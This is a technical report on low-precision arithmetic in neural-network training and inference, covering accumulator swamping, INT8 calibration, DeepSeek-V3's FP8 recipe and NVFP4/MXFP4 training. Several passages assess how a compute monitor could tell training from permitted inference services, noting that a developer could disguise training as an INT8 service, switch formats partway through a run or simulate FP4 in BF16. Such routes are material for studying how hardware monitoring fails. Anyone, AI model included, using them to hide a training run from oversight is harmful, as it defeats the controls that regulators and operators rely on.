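A long sum can stall just as a weight can. Since BF16 rounds 256 + 1 back to 256, a program that adds a thousand ones in BF16 gets 256. A running count of ones stops at 2,048 in FP16 and at 16,777,216 in FP32.

Wang, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deep Neural Networks with 8-bit Floating Point Numbers*, call this "swamping". They added random numbers with an average of 1 in their own 16-bit format, and the total stopped growing after about 4,096 terms. Real products have both signs and partly cancel, so their sums grow more slowly, but swamping still occurs when the average is not zero or a few products are very large. Cutting the accumulators from 32 to 16 bits significantly worsened the result of training ResNet18, an image classifier.

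The 2017 paper gives less evidence for FP32 accumulation than for the other two techniques. Narang and colleagues write that some networks failed to match FP32 accuracy without it, but they give no figures comparing runs with and without it.

Training can also avoid swamping without FP32. Wang and colleagues at IBM split each long sum into chunks of 64 products, added up each chunk, and then added the partial sums. In BF16, 1,024 ones would give sixteen partial sums of exactly 64, which add up to exactly 1,024. Using this method and stochastic rounding of the weight updates, they trained ResNet-50, a larger classifier, with 8-bit operands and 16-bit sums. Its error rate was 28.28%, compared with 27.86% in FP32. Commercial chips do not always accumulate in full FP32 either. NVIDIA's FP8 units keep only 14 bits, according to Lee and colleagues.

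Inference needs wide accumulators too. Google's first AI chip, the inference-only Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), added up its 8-bit integer products in 32-bit accumulators, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). The largest product of two positive INT8 numbers is 127 × 127 = 16,129. A 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, can hold the sum of two such products but not three, while a 32-bit integer can hold the sum of about 133,000. Some x86 processors pass INT8 products through a 16-bit step, and *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that saturation in that step can make models less accurate.

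Those accumulators held integers, so FP32 accumulation could at most have distinguished training from INT8 inference. Zamirai and colleagues note that a 32-bit accumulator needs little hardware compared with a multiplier and has become standard in TPUs and GPUs. FP16 and BF16 inference normally use FP32 accumulation too, so it was never a reliable sign of training, even when all training used it.

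### Why inference could use 8-bit integers

According to Jouppi and colleagues, multiplying two 8-bit integers uses about a sixth of the energy and chip area of an FP16 multiplication. Training would have benefited from that saving as much as inference did, but it could not easily tolerate rounding to 8-bit integers.

A finished model tolerates lower precision mainly because its weights are fixed. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1. INT8 with a scale factor of 1/127 can represent them in steps of 0.0079, so a weight of 0.6 becomes 76/127, or 0.5984. The weights are rounded only once, and none changes by more than 0.004. Many of these errors cancel in a sum over thousands of weights, so the rounding barely affects the model's output. During training, steps of this size can stop a model from learning, because small updates are rounded away. BF16 has almost exactly the same step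 size just above 1, where an update of 0.001 disappears.

Rounding errors during inference also have no lasting effect on the model. They pass from layer to layer and, in a language model, from one generated word to the next, but every new query starts from the same stored weights. In training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a consistent error can build up over thousands of updates.

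An operator can also choose the scale factors in advance, which is called calibration. In *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference*, Wu, Judd and colleagues (2020) ran sample data through trained models, recorded the range of the activations and compared several ways of setting the scale. A large BERT model scored 91.0 on a question-answering test in FP32. With INT8 weights and activations, it scored 85.9 when the scale covered every recorded activation, 90.2 when the scale cut off the largest 0.001%, and 26.2 when it cut off the largest 0.1%. The operator can try all of these scales on a finished model and keep the best, but in training the values keep changing. Kalamkar and colleagues observed that even training with 16-bit integers required separate scale factors for small blocks of values.

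Calibration did not always preserve accuracy. The best INT8 version of MobileNet v1, a compact image classifier, reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 71.9% in FP32. Wu and colleagues recovered the loss with quantization-aware training, which continues training the model while rounding its values as they will be rounded in deployment, so that the weights adapt. They also tried leaving the most sensitive layers in floating point. For the BERT model with the simplest calibration, this meant leaving 141 of 244 layers in floating point. Even when INT8 was the usual format for efficient inference, a monitor could therefore have found a permitted service doing much of its computation in wider formats.

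## Training with 8-bit matrix multiplications

FP8 training avoids lost updates by converting only the operands of the matrix multiplications to 8 bits and keeping the master weights in higher precision. The remaining difficulty is mostly FP8's limited range. A gradient much smaller than the largest one in its tensor may round to zero, and an unexpectedly large value may saturate. The two FP8 formats were proposed in 2022, and the first public demonstration in a very large model, DeepSeek-V3, came just over two years later, at the end of 2024.

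### One scale per tensor

The early recipes used E4M3 in the forward pass and E5M2 for gradients, with one scale factor per tensor. The scale factor brings the largest value in the tensor close to the largest value the format can represent. If the largest gradient in a tensor is 1, E4M3 rounds everything smaller than about 1/459,000 to zero, while E5M2 keeps values down to about 1/7,500,000,000. This wider range was the reason to use E5M2 for gradients despite its coarser spacing.

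*End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) describes two ways to choose the scale. "Current scaling" uses the largest value in the current tensor, which requires a pass over the data before rounding can start. "Delayed scaling" uses the largest values from earlier steps, which is quicker, but those values can be out of date. If the recorded maximum is 100, for example, a new value of 150 saturates to 100. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) calls delayed scaling standard in low-precision software and identifies its reliance on outdated values as its weakness.

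These methods worked in many tests. *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (2023) reports that GPT and Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters matched higher-precision results with FP8 used only in the linear layers. In *μnit Scaling*, Narayan, Gupta and colleagues (2025) removed the need to keep changing the scales by adjusting the model's design so that its values stay in a suitable range. They trained models of 1 to 13 billion parameters with all hidden linear layers in FP8. These models matched the quality of models trained at higher precision, and training was up to 33% faster.

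However, when a tensor has a single scale, one outlier can reduce precision throughout the tensor, because E4M3 has full precision only down to about 1/29,000 of its largest value.

### DeepSeek-V3, step by step

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used much smaller groups. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which a gating module sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks. The model has 671 billion parameters, and each token uses 37 billion of them. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips from NVIDIA's Hopper generation.

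In each linear layer, the program divides the activations into 1 × 128 tiles, each covering one token and 128 neighbouring channels. It finds the largest magnitude in each tile, computes a scale from it and rounds the tile to E4M3. A token has 7,168 channels in this model, so it gets 56 scales. An outlier can now reduce the precision of only the 127 other values in its tile. The weights get one scale per 128 × 128 block. Transposing a square block doesn't change its shape, so the program can use the same rounded weights in the forward pass and their transpose in the backward pass.

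All three of the layer's multiplications, forward and backward, then take FP8 inputs and produce BF16 or FP32 outputs. In theory, this makes the arithmetic twice as fast as in BF16. It also lets the program save activations for the backward pass in FP8, which halves the memory they take.

DeepSeek used E4M3 for every operand, including gradients. Each tile has its own scale, so the format only has to cover the spread among 128 neighbouring values, and E5M2's wider range no longer justifies losing a mantissa bit. Lee and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that used E4M3 in the backward pass.

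Computing the weight gradient takes an extra step because that multiplication sums over tokens, while the saved tiles run along channels. The program reads the saved activations back, transposes them and rounds them again in tiles of 128 tokens by one channel. DeepSeek accepted this second rounding for most layers. The inputs of the linear layer after attention (the part of the model that relates tokens to each other) were too sensitive for it, because the backward pass of attention also uses them. DeepSeek stored these inputs in a custom 12-bit format, E5M6, with power-of-two scales so that changing the tiles adds no further error.

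The program also uses FP8 for some of the traffic between chips. It sends activations to the experts in FP8 and collects the results in BF16.

### Accumulation on Hopper chips

DeepSeek found that the H800's FP8 units do not add up products in full FP32. The chip takes 32 products at a time, shifts them to line up with the largest and keeps only the top 14 bits of each. If the largest product is near 1,000, the chip discards everything finer than roughly 0.06 in the other 31. The running total also has 14 bits of precision. If the chip added 1 to it repeatedly, the total would stop growing at 16,384, about a thousandth of the limit in FP32. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the register as a 22-bit format with 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 13 mantissa bits. The fourteenth bit of precision is a leading 1 that is not stored.

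The loss of precision grows with the length of the sum. In a preliminary test, DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices, with each entry of the result a sum of 4,096 products, and the largest relative error was almost 2%. Some FP8 software nevertheless used this method of accumulation by default.

DeepSeek's remedy resembles the chunked sums that IBM researchers used in 2018. After every 128 products, the program copies the partial sum out of the matrix unit and adds it to an FP32 register in the chip's general-purpose cores. It thus splits a sum of 4,096 products into 32 short sums in limited precision and adds their results in FP32. The interval of 128 was the shortest that improved accuracy significantly without a substantial slowdown.

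The program can apply the scales at the same interval. Each group of 128 products involves one activation tile and one weight block, so the program can multiply the partial sum by their two scales before adding it to the register. If the sum of the FP8 products is 5,000 and the scales are 0.01 and 0.0005, the group adds 0.025 to the result.

This unusual movement of data does not distinguish training from serving, because the forward multiplication, which both perform, uses it too. An operator who serves a model with the same tiles, blocks and chips has the same reason to use it. It is also a workaround for one generation of hardware. DeepSeek asked chipmakers for more precise accumulation and for matrix units that apply the scales themselves, and the matrix units in Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation, do apply the scales.

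### What stayed wider

DeepSeek kept some modules in their original format because they are sensitive to rounding, and others because they use so little compute that lowering their precision would save almost nothing.

| Part of the computation | Format in DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Operands of the three multiplications in linear layers | FP8 (E4M3) |
| Outputs of those multiplications | BF16 or FP32 |
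| Embedding, output head, expert gating, normalization and attention | BF16 or FP32 |
| Most saved inputs of linear layers | FP8 |
| Saved inputs of the linear layer after attention | E5M6 (12 bits) |
| Master weights | FP32 |
| Weight gradients, while the program adds them up over a batch | FP32 |
| The optimizer's two running averages (moments) | BF16 |

The modules in the third row also run during inference, so their wider format is poor evidence of training. The values in the last three rows exist only during training. DeepSeek narrowed the optimizer moments from FP32 to BF16 and saw no loss of quality, but kept the master weights and gradients in FP32 for numerical stability.

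### The comparison with BF16

DeepSeek tested the recipe by training two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16. It trained one with about 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and another with about 230 billion parameters on around 0.9 trillion tokens. For both models, the training loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16.

DeepSeek also tried 128 × 128 blocks instead of tiles for all the tensors involved in computing the input gradient, which would have made the second rounding unnecessary. A model with 16 billion parameters diverged in a run of about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek hypothesizes that this happened because gradients differ greatly in size from one token to another. Tiles give each token its own scale, but a block uses a single scale for 128 tokens. If one token's gradients are 500,000 times as large as another's in the same block, E4M3 rounds the smaller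 ones to zero.

DeepSeek did not train the full model in BF16, so nobody knows what loss that would have given. The full run also used 11 and 16 times as many tokens as the two test runs. Zhao and colleagues explain that full-scale comparisons are too expensive, and that the company tries each technique on small models before doing one complete run. The full run had no loss spike that required going back to an earlier checkpoint, but it may still have ended at a slightly worse loss than a BF16 run would have.

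DeepSeek says a gap of 0.25% is well within the randomness of training, but its appendix reports no repeated runs to measure this randomness. The appendix compares only loss, not scores on tasks. It also does not test whether training can work without FP32 master weights, since the FP8 recipe keeps them.

### The dispute over stability

Lee and colleagues, at the South Korean company NAVER Cloud, doubted that training in FP8 saves money, though they did not argue that it is impossible. They argued that a faster step helps little if training fails more often or needs more steps. A divergence wastes all the computing since the last saved copy of the model, and a developer who trains only in FP8 cannot know how well BF16 would have worked.

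Lee and colleagues tested MS-AMP, an open-source package for FP8 training, on two small models. A Llama model with 120 million parameters learned equally well in FP8 and BF16 on a carefully filtered set of web texts. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on another dataset, did worse in FP8 than in BF16, and six times as many training steps did not close the gap. Rounding the output head to FP8 as well made the gap much larger. They suspect that the quality of the data mattered, but the two experiments also used different models.

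They then simulated formats between BF16 and FP8 by removing one mantissa bit at a time. To detect training problems before the loss rises, they measured "sharpness", which is roughly the largest percentage increase in the loss that a tiny change to the model's raw next-token scores can cause. The table gives their results for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters.

| Exponent and mantissa bits | Sharpness after 1,000 steps | Sharpness after 5,000 steps | Training loss |
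|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 (BF16) | 0.192 | 0.215 | normal |
| 8 and 5 | 0.191 | 0.628 | normal so far |
| 8 and 4 | 0.205 | 1.439 | diverged |
| 8 and 3 | 0.209 | 1.927 | diverged |

The last row has as many mantissa bits as E4M3 and far more range, yet the model diverged within 5,000 steps, whereas DeepSeek-V3 did not. The simulation was harsher than real FP8 training. It cut off the surplus bits instead of rounding, which makes every value smaller or leaves it unchanged, so the errors cannot cancel. It also reduced the precision of each multiplication's outputs, which DeepSeek left in BF16 or FP32. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that training becomes less stable with fewer bits, but it is a weaker guide to whether a particular FP8 recipe will be stable.

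DeepSeek-V3 appeared while Lee and colleagues were finishing their paper. They took it as confirmation that the earlier recipes were not good enough, because otherwise DeepSeek would not have needed such elaborate custom programs. They also cite a 2024 result by Fishman and colleagues, in which Llama models with 7 billion parameters began to diverge in FP8 only after 200 billion tokens, too late for short tests to detect.

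The same problem later appeared in the training of Apertus, an openly documented language model. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers switched the 8-billion-parameter version to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens, using current scaling for all linear layers. Training became 26% faster, and the loss rose by only about 0.01. Training was stable for 300 billion tokens, but then the loss rose more substantially. The developers went back to their earlier settings and did not use FP8 in the main run. In separate work, they made FP8 training more stable by moving the model's normalization layers, which greatly reduced the outliers.

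Results with smaller groups have been better. *Puro-2B* (2026), a project to train a small model on consumer graphics cards, used DeepSeek's tile and block sizes from the first step. In matched runs at five model sizes, FP8 raised the validation loss by 0.0031 to 0.0039. But those runs used 20 tokens per parameter, so a 2-billion-parameter model would train on only 40 billion tokens, far short of the point at which Fishman's models failed. *MOSS* (2025) reports nearly identical loss curves for a 7-billion-parameter model in FP8 and BF16, and 34% faster training in FP8.

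Several developers have since completed large FP8 runs, which resolves the practical doubt. The complaint about missing comparisons still applies, because developers usually don't run a BF16 version at full scale to compare with the FP8 run.

### Large models trained in FP8

Zhao and colleagues write that no large open-source model before DeepSeek-V3 had used FP8 for training. Several followed in 2025 and 2026.

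Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that the company was pre-training Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly 2 trillion parameters, in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs. Meta wrote that using FP8 did not sacrifice quality, but published neither the recipe nor a comparison. Behemoth is also a weak example of success because, according to Glenn K. Lockwood's notes on *llama 4*, Meta abandoned it before release for performing poorly. The notes do not link the poor performance to FP8.

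Ling-1T, from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 1 trillion parameters. It belongs to the Ling 2.0 family, which *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes as the largest open-source model family trained entirely in FP8. Training used DeepSeek's group sizes, and after 900 billion tokens the loss was within 0.25% of the loss with BF16. As with other FP8 labels, "entirely" does not necessarily mean that stored values were also in FP8.

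*A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the South Korean company SKT trained a model on as many as 1,536 Hopper chips with a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. SKT used the older method instead of DeepSeek's, with E4M3 in the forward pass, E5M2 in the backward pass and one scale per tensor. Like DeepSeek, it kept the weights and gradients in FP32 and the optimizer's moments in BF16. The older method can therefore also work at scale, and Apertus's trouble with a single scale per tensor does not affect every model.

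| Model | Year of report | FP8 method | Published evidence on FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | E4M3, tiles and blocks | loss within 0.25% of BF16 on two smaller models |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 2025 | not published | computing speed per chip |
| Ling-1T | 2025 | tiles and blocks | loss within 0.25% of BF16 after 900 billion tokens |
| A.X K1 | 2026 | E4M3 and E5M2, one scale per tensor | 10.6% gain in speed |

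*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's training software, adds MiniMax-M2 to the list of large models trained with the tile-and-block method. It recommends that method for Hopper chips and says developers can turn on FP8 with a few lines of code. DeepSeek's engineers had to build their own implementation, but developers can now use a setting in a standard library. The list covers only developers who disclose their methods, and the makers of the leading closed models mostly do not publish their training formats.

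FP8 speeds up training by less than the doubling that the arithmetic suggests. In Puro-2B, FP8 accelerates 72% of the computation. If that part takes half as long and the rest is unchanged, a step takes 0.28 + 0.36 = 0.64 of its former time, so training could be at most about 1.6 times as fast. Rounding, finding the scales and moving data between chips reduce the gain further. For a 671-billion-parameter model on Hopper chips, the speeds in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) imply that the best FP8 setup was only about 3% faster than BF16. Developers still have a commercial reason to narrow the operands, but it can be weak on older chips.

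Blackwell has matrix instructions for MXFP8, which uses the same block scaling as MXFP4 but with FP8 values. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), Hopper can multiply FP8 numbers but has no instruction that takes block scales. NVIDIA's software uses MXFP8 as its default FP8 method on Blackwell.

Developers have also started to use FP8 in parts of the model that DeepSeek left in wider formats. *FLAMIA* (2026) describes attention with MXFP8 operands. In its tests, models with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens reached a final training loss of 2.397 with MXFP8 attention and 2.392 with BF16 attention. The average score on five tasks was 57.4% with MXFP8 and 58.3% with BF16. A single small model is limited evidence, but it suggests that attention does not have to remain in 16 bits.

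### INT8 training

The main weakness of 8-bit integers for training is their narrow range, although inference hardware has long supported them. When a group of values shares one scale, INT8 rounds any value smaller than 1/254 of the largest to zero, while E4M3 does so only below about 1/459,000. INT8 has finer steps near the largest value, so it can be more accurate when a group has no outliers.

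Early experiments gave mixed results. *LLM.int8()* (2022), mainly a paper about inference, also tests INT8 training against a 32-bit baseline. INT8 worked well in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. When the linear layers around attention also used INT8, a 209-million-parameter language model still trained normally, but a 1.1-billion-parameter language model and a translation model performed worse than the baseline. The paper concludes that the linear layers around attention need additional techniques or another data type at scale.

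Researchers have continued to work on such techniques. The survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites INT8 methods from 2020 and 2021 for image networks, and from 2024 and 2025 for transformers, the architecture of language models. One of them, Jetfire, quantizes block by block, much as FP8 developers learned to do. The evidence shows that INT8 training works in research, but not whether any developer has used it for a large production model. The developers in the table above who disclosed a format all chose FP8.

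A monitor should not treat INT8 as proof of inference, because a developer who wanted to disguise training as an INT8 inference service could start from published INT8 training methods. However, there is no public record of those methods succeeding at the scale of DeepSeek-V3.

### Precision cues after FP8

Operand width no longer distinguishes training from permitted services. A training run like DeepSeek-V3's does most of its arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, while a permitted service may run in BF16. A monitor who looked for wide operands could flag the service and miss the training run.

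E5M2 is now optional in training. Some developers, such as SKT, still use it for gradients, but the method that NVIDIA recommends for Hopper uses E4M3 for all tensors. The absence of E5M2 is therefore only weak evidence that a workload is not training.

FP8 training still differs from inference in how the program handles rounded numbers. For example, it rounds the weights repeatedly and, with small groups, regroups saved activations to compute the weight gradient. A monitor would need to see individual operations or the layout of data in memory to notice these differences.

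Most of the higher precision that remains is in storage. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* finds that MXFP8 leaves the memory for persistent training state about the same, because it changes the operands but not the master weights or optimizer state. Developers can also narrow part of that state, as DeepSeek did by storing optimizer moments in BF16, but all the recipes published in detail for the large models above still kept FP32 master weights while using 8-bit multiplications.

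## Training with 4-bit matrix multiplications

FP4 training shortens the operands of matrix multiplications from 8 bits to 4. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips multiply FP4 numbers two or three times as fast as FP8 numbers, depending on the chip version, and FP4 operands take about half as much memory. By mid-2026 NVIDIA had used FP4 to pretrain two released language models, the larger with 550 billion parameters. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of general text.) Both runs kept some layers in wider formats, because larger models have tended to diverge when every layer uses FP4.

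### Why FP4 is harder than FP8

FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes, or fifteen values counting signs. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* compares these values to the marks on a tiny ruler, which the scale factor positions over the real numbers. If the scale maps the largest value in a block to 6, FP4's maximum, every value smaller than 1/24 of it rounds to zero. With that scaling, if one value in an NVFP4 block is 25 times as large as each of the other fifteen, those fifteen all round to zero. In E4M3, scaled to its own maximum, the threshold is about 1/459,000 of the largest value.

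The values that don't round to zero are also less accurate. A scaled value of 4.9 becomes 4 in FP4, an error of 18%, while E4M3 would store it as 5, an error of 2%. Blackwell's FP4 units need both operands in FP4, so training has to round activations and gradients this coarsely as well as weights.

Round-to-nearest is especially harmful for gradients because it rounds small ones to zero at every step. Wang and colleagues at AMD describe this as reducing the effective learning rate.

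In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA's researchers report that training diverged early when they used NVFP4 in every linear layer of a model with 1.2 billion parameters, with one scale per 16 values and round-to-nearest throughout. To prevent this, their full recipe uses wider formats for some layers and adds Hadamard transforms, two-dimensional weight scales and stochastic rounding.

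### Wider formats for sensitive layers

The last layers of the network are the most sensitive to FP4. The 1.2-billion-parameter model trained stably when its last four blocks (groups of layers) stayed in BF16, or when its first two and last two did, but not when only its first four did. The researchers found that rounding caused larger errors in the weight gradients of the last layers than in those of other layers.

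For a larger 12-billion-parameter model, they kept the first two and the last eight of 62 blocks in BF16. These blocks contain 16% of the linear layers. This was cautious, since training was also stable with only the last four blocks in BF16.

### Randomized Hadamard transforms

A Hadamard transform spreads an outlier over a group of values before rounding. The simplest version replaces two numbers with their sum and their difference. Applying it to both inputs of a matrix multiplication only scales the result by a constant. For example, multiplying the pairs (3, 1) and (2, 5) entry by entry and adding the products gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. The transform turns the pairs into (4, 2) and (7, −3), which give 4 × 7 + 2 × (−3) = 22, twice the original result.

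NVIDIA's recipe uses a 16 × 16 matrix H whose entries are all 1/4 or −1/4, with signs arranged so that HᵀH is the identity matrix I. The recipe applies H only in the weight-gradient multiplication, dW = dOᵀ X. That multiplication sums over tokens, so H mixes the values of 16 tokens at a time:

(H dO)ᵀ (H X) = dOᵀ Hᵀ H X = dOᵀ I X = dOᵀ X

Without rounding, the two transforms would cancel exactly. The program rounds H dO and H X to FP4 instead of dO and X, so the rounding errors are different. For example, the transform turns a group of one 16 and fifteen zeros into sixteen values of 4 or −4. The largest value falls to a quarter of its original size, and the scale shrinks with it.

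The transform can also do the opposite and turn sixteen equal values of 4 into a single 16 and fifteen zeros. To make this unlikely, the program first flips the signs of some of the values at random. It flips the same positions in both operands, so the flips also cancel in the product. NVIDIA drew one random set of signs and used it in all layers for the whole run. The random signs improved the 12-billion-parameter model but made no difference to the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

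In the small model, transforming the operands of the other two multiplications made the loss worse. The researchers suspect that the transform adds rounding error, which can outweigh the benefit of spreading outliers. In the larger model, a 4 × 4 transform matrix raised the loss, and a 128 × 128 matrix was only slightly better than the 16 × 16 one.

### Two-dimensional weight scales

With ordinary blocks, training needs two quantized versions of the weights, one scaled by row blocks and one by column blocks, and the two can differ. Suppose a weight of 0.9 has a neighbour of 12 in its row block, while the largest value in its column block is 1.2. The row scale is 12/6 = 2, so the weight becomes 0.45, rounds to 0.5 and is scaled back to 1. The column scale is 1.2/6 = 0.2, so the weight becomes 4.5, rounds to 4 and is scaled back to 0.8. The backward pass then computes gradients for a slightly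 different model than the forward pass used.

To keep the weights consistent, NVIDIA gives each 16 × 16 square of them a single scale, as DeepSeek did with 128 × 128 squares in FP8. If 12 is the largest value in its square, the weight of 0.9 then comes back as 1 in both directions. Sharing a scale across the square makes the weights somewhat less accurate, because one outlier now affects 255 other weights instead of 15. The loss still improved in the 1.2-billion-parameter model. Activations and gradients keep blocks of 16 values, since training is less sensitive to inconsistent activations.

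### Stochastic rounding of gradients

Like other 4-bit training methods, the recipe uses stochastic rounding for gradients in both backward multiplications and round-to-nearest for everything else. The 1.2-billion-parameter model diverged when the researchers also used stochastic rounding on weights or activations. A likely reason is that stochastic rounding makes larger individual errors than round-to-nearest, and nothing offsets them in the forward pass.

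### The 12-billion-parameter experiment

NVIDIA tested the complete recipe on a model that combines attention with Mamba-2 layers, which carry a fixed-size summary of the preceding text. It trained the model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and again in FP8, using DeepSeek's tile and block sizes for the FP8 run. For the first 80% of training, the NVFP4 model's validation loss was less than 1% above the FP8 model's. The gap widened to just over 1.5% as the learning rate fell towards the end. For comparison, DeepSeek found a gap of at most 0.25% between FP8 and BF16.

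Scores on tasks did not get consistently worse.

| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.62% | 62.58% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 77.36% | 76.57% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08% | 92.27% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32% | 81.48% |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 81.87% | 85.53% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 59.93% | 57.43% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 59.11% | 55.91% |

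The two models' MMLU-Pro scores are too close for the test to show which is better. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two other models three times each with the same NVFP4 recipe. The MMLU-Pro scores differed between runs by 6.3% of the score for one model and 9.8% for the other. NVIDIA's comparison has only one run per format, so it can rule out a large loss of ability but not a loss of a point or two. The FP4 model did worse on both programming tests, which NVIDIA's researchers think may be noise.

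The researchers ran ablations from a checkpoint at 3.43 trillion tokens, removing one part of the recipe at a time. The loss rose when they removed stochastic rounding, the Hadamard transforms or the two-dimensional scales, and when they kept fewer blocks in BF16.

Switching from FP4 to BF16 late in the run, after 8.2 trillion tokens, closed the gap to FP8. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with only about 6% of the run's computation in BF16. A developer could therefore train mostly in FP4 and finish in BF16, so a monitor who saw only part of the run could not infer the formats used in the rest.

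### What stayed in BF16 or FP32

The following table lists the formats in the 12-billion-parameter experiment.

| Part of the computation | Format | Also part of inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Operands of most linear layers | NVFP4 | yes |
| Linear layers in the first two and last eight blocks | BF16 | yes |
| Outputs of the matrix multiplications | BF16 or FP32 | yes |
| Embeddings, output head, normalization, nonlinear functions, and the multiplications and softmax inside attention | BF16 or FP32 | yes |
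| Weight gradients, while the program adds them up | FP32 | no |
| Master weights | FP32 | no |
| Optimizer state | FP32 | no |

The BF16 layers can take up much of the running time even if they are few. Suppose that 15% of the matrix arithmetic stays in BF16 and the rest runs four times as fast in FP4. The total time is then 0.15 + 0.85/4 = 0.36 of the time needed with everything in BF16, and the BF16 layers account for 41% of it. But an operator may also keep sensitive layers in BF16 when serving a model, so this share is weak evidence of training. The last three rows are more specific to training, though they involve little arithmetic.

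### Simulated and native FP4

According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the 12-billion-parameter experiment simulated NVFP4. The program rounded each operand to a value that NVFP4 can represent, converted it back to BF16 and multiplied in BF16. This reproduces the rounding errors of FP4 but saves no time. The experiment is good evidence about whether a model can learn with such errors, but a monitor who could see the operand formats would have seen BF16.

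FP4 training becomes worth using when the chip multiplies the 4-bit numbers directly, which is called native FP4 training. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Robert Hu, 2026) measured the speed of native training on 8-billion-parameter models trained on up to 160 billion tokens.

| Method | Tokens per second per GPU | Speed relative to BF16 | Final training loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
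| BF16 | 18,800 | 1 | none |
| NVFP4 with NVIDIA's library | 27,600 | 1.47 | 1.34% |
| NVFP4 with NVIDIA's library, last four blocks in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44 | 0.87% |
| MXFP4 with Hu's own programs | 37,200 | 1.98 | 2.11% |

FP4 arithmetic is at least four times as fast as BF16 on these chips, but the program also has to find scales, round values and rearrange them for the backward pass. Keeping the last four blocks in BF16 reduced speed by only 2% and removed about a third of the loss gap. Developers who only want good models at low cost therefore have little reason to switch these blocks to FP4.

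### MXFP4 and weight oscillation

MXFP4 is harder to train with than NVFP4 because it has larger blocks and only power-of-two scales. If the largest value in a block is slightly above 3 and the program rounds the scale up to avoid saturation, the scale becomes 1 and the block never uses the magnitudes 4 and 6. In NVIDIA's comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, training loss was about 2.5% above BF16 with MXFP4 and 1.5% above with NVFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss.

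AMD researchers have reduced the disadvantage by suppressing weight oscillation. Oscillation occurs because the optimizer updates a master weight in small steps, while the multiplication uses only its rounded value. With a scale of 1, the rounding boundary between 2 and 3 is 2.5. If a master weight moves back and forth between 2.49 and 2.51, the weight used in the multiplication jumps between 2 and 3.

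A change in the scale can have the same effect. Under the conversion rule in the MX specification, a block's scale goes from 1 to 2 when its largest value rises from 7.99 to 8.01. A weight of 1.4 in that block is then rounded to 1 instead of 1.5, although the weight itself has not changed. Such jumps are most harmful late in training, when the model needs only small adjustments.

Wang and colleagues adapted a remedy from an earlier method, TetraJet-v2. Over 200 steps, the program adds up how far each master weight moves and how far its rounded version moves. If the second distance is more than four times the first, the program sets the master weight to its current rounded value. The weight in the example moves 200 × 0.02 = 4, and its rounded version moves 200. The ratio is 50, so the program sets the master weight to 2 or 3. It then has to move 0.5 to reach the boundary again.

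They tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters that OpenAI released. They trained it from scratch for a benchmark from MLPerf, an industry group's set of standard performance tests. The benchmark's target was a validation loss of 3.34. The FP4 runs also used randomized Hadamard transforms, two-dimensional weight scales and stochastic rounding.

| Method | Validation loss after 16,128 steps | Steps to target | Extra steps |
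|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 3.3283 | 15,360 | none |
| MXFP4 | 3.3418 | 18,432 | 20% |
| MXFP4 with oscillation suppressed | 3.3350 | 16,128 | 5% |

The step counts are approximate because the program measured validation loss only every 768 steps. That interval is 5% of 15,360, so the true overhead could be from almost nothing to about 10%. An alternative optimizer, M+Adam, also needed 5% more steps.

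The experiment was also short, covering about 2.1 billion tokens (16,128 steps of 16 sequences, each 8,192 tokens long), less than a four-thousandth of the data in NVIDIA's main experiment. The AMD MI300X chips have no FP4 units, so the experiment again simulated FP4, and the paper reports no gain in speed.

In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1-8B to a fixed benchmark target on AMD's newer MI355X chips, which do have FP4 units. They started from FP8 and switched one multiplication after another to MXFP4. With MXFP4 in the forward multiplication, training needed 8–9% more tokens than with FP8. Adding the input gradient raised this to 10–11%, and adding the weight gradient raised it to 26–27%. A Hadamard transform without random signs brought the overhead back to 8–9%. Each step was 20% faster than in FP8,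 so the whole run was still 9–10% faster.

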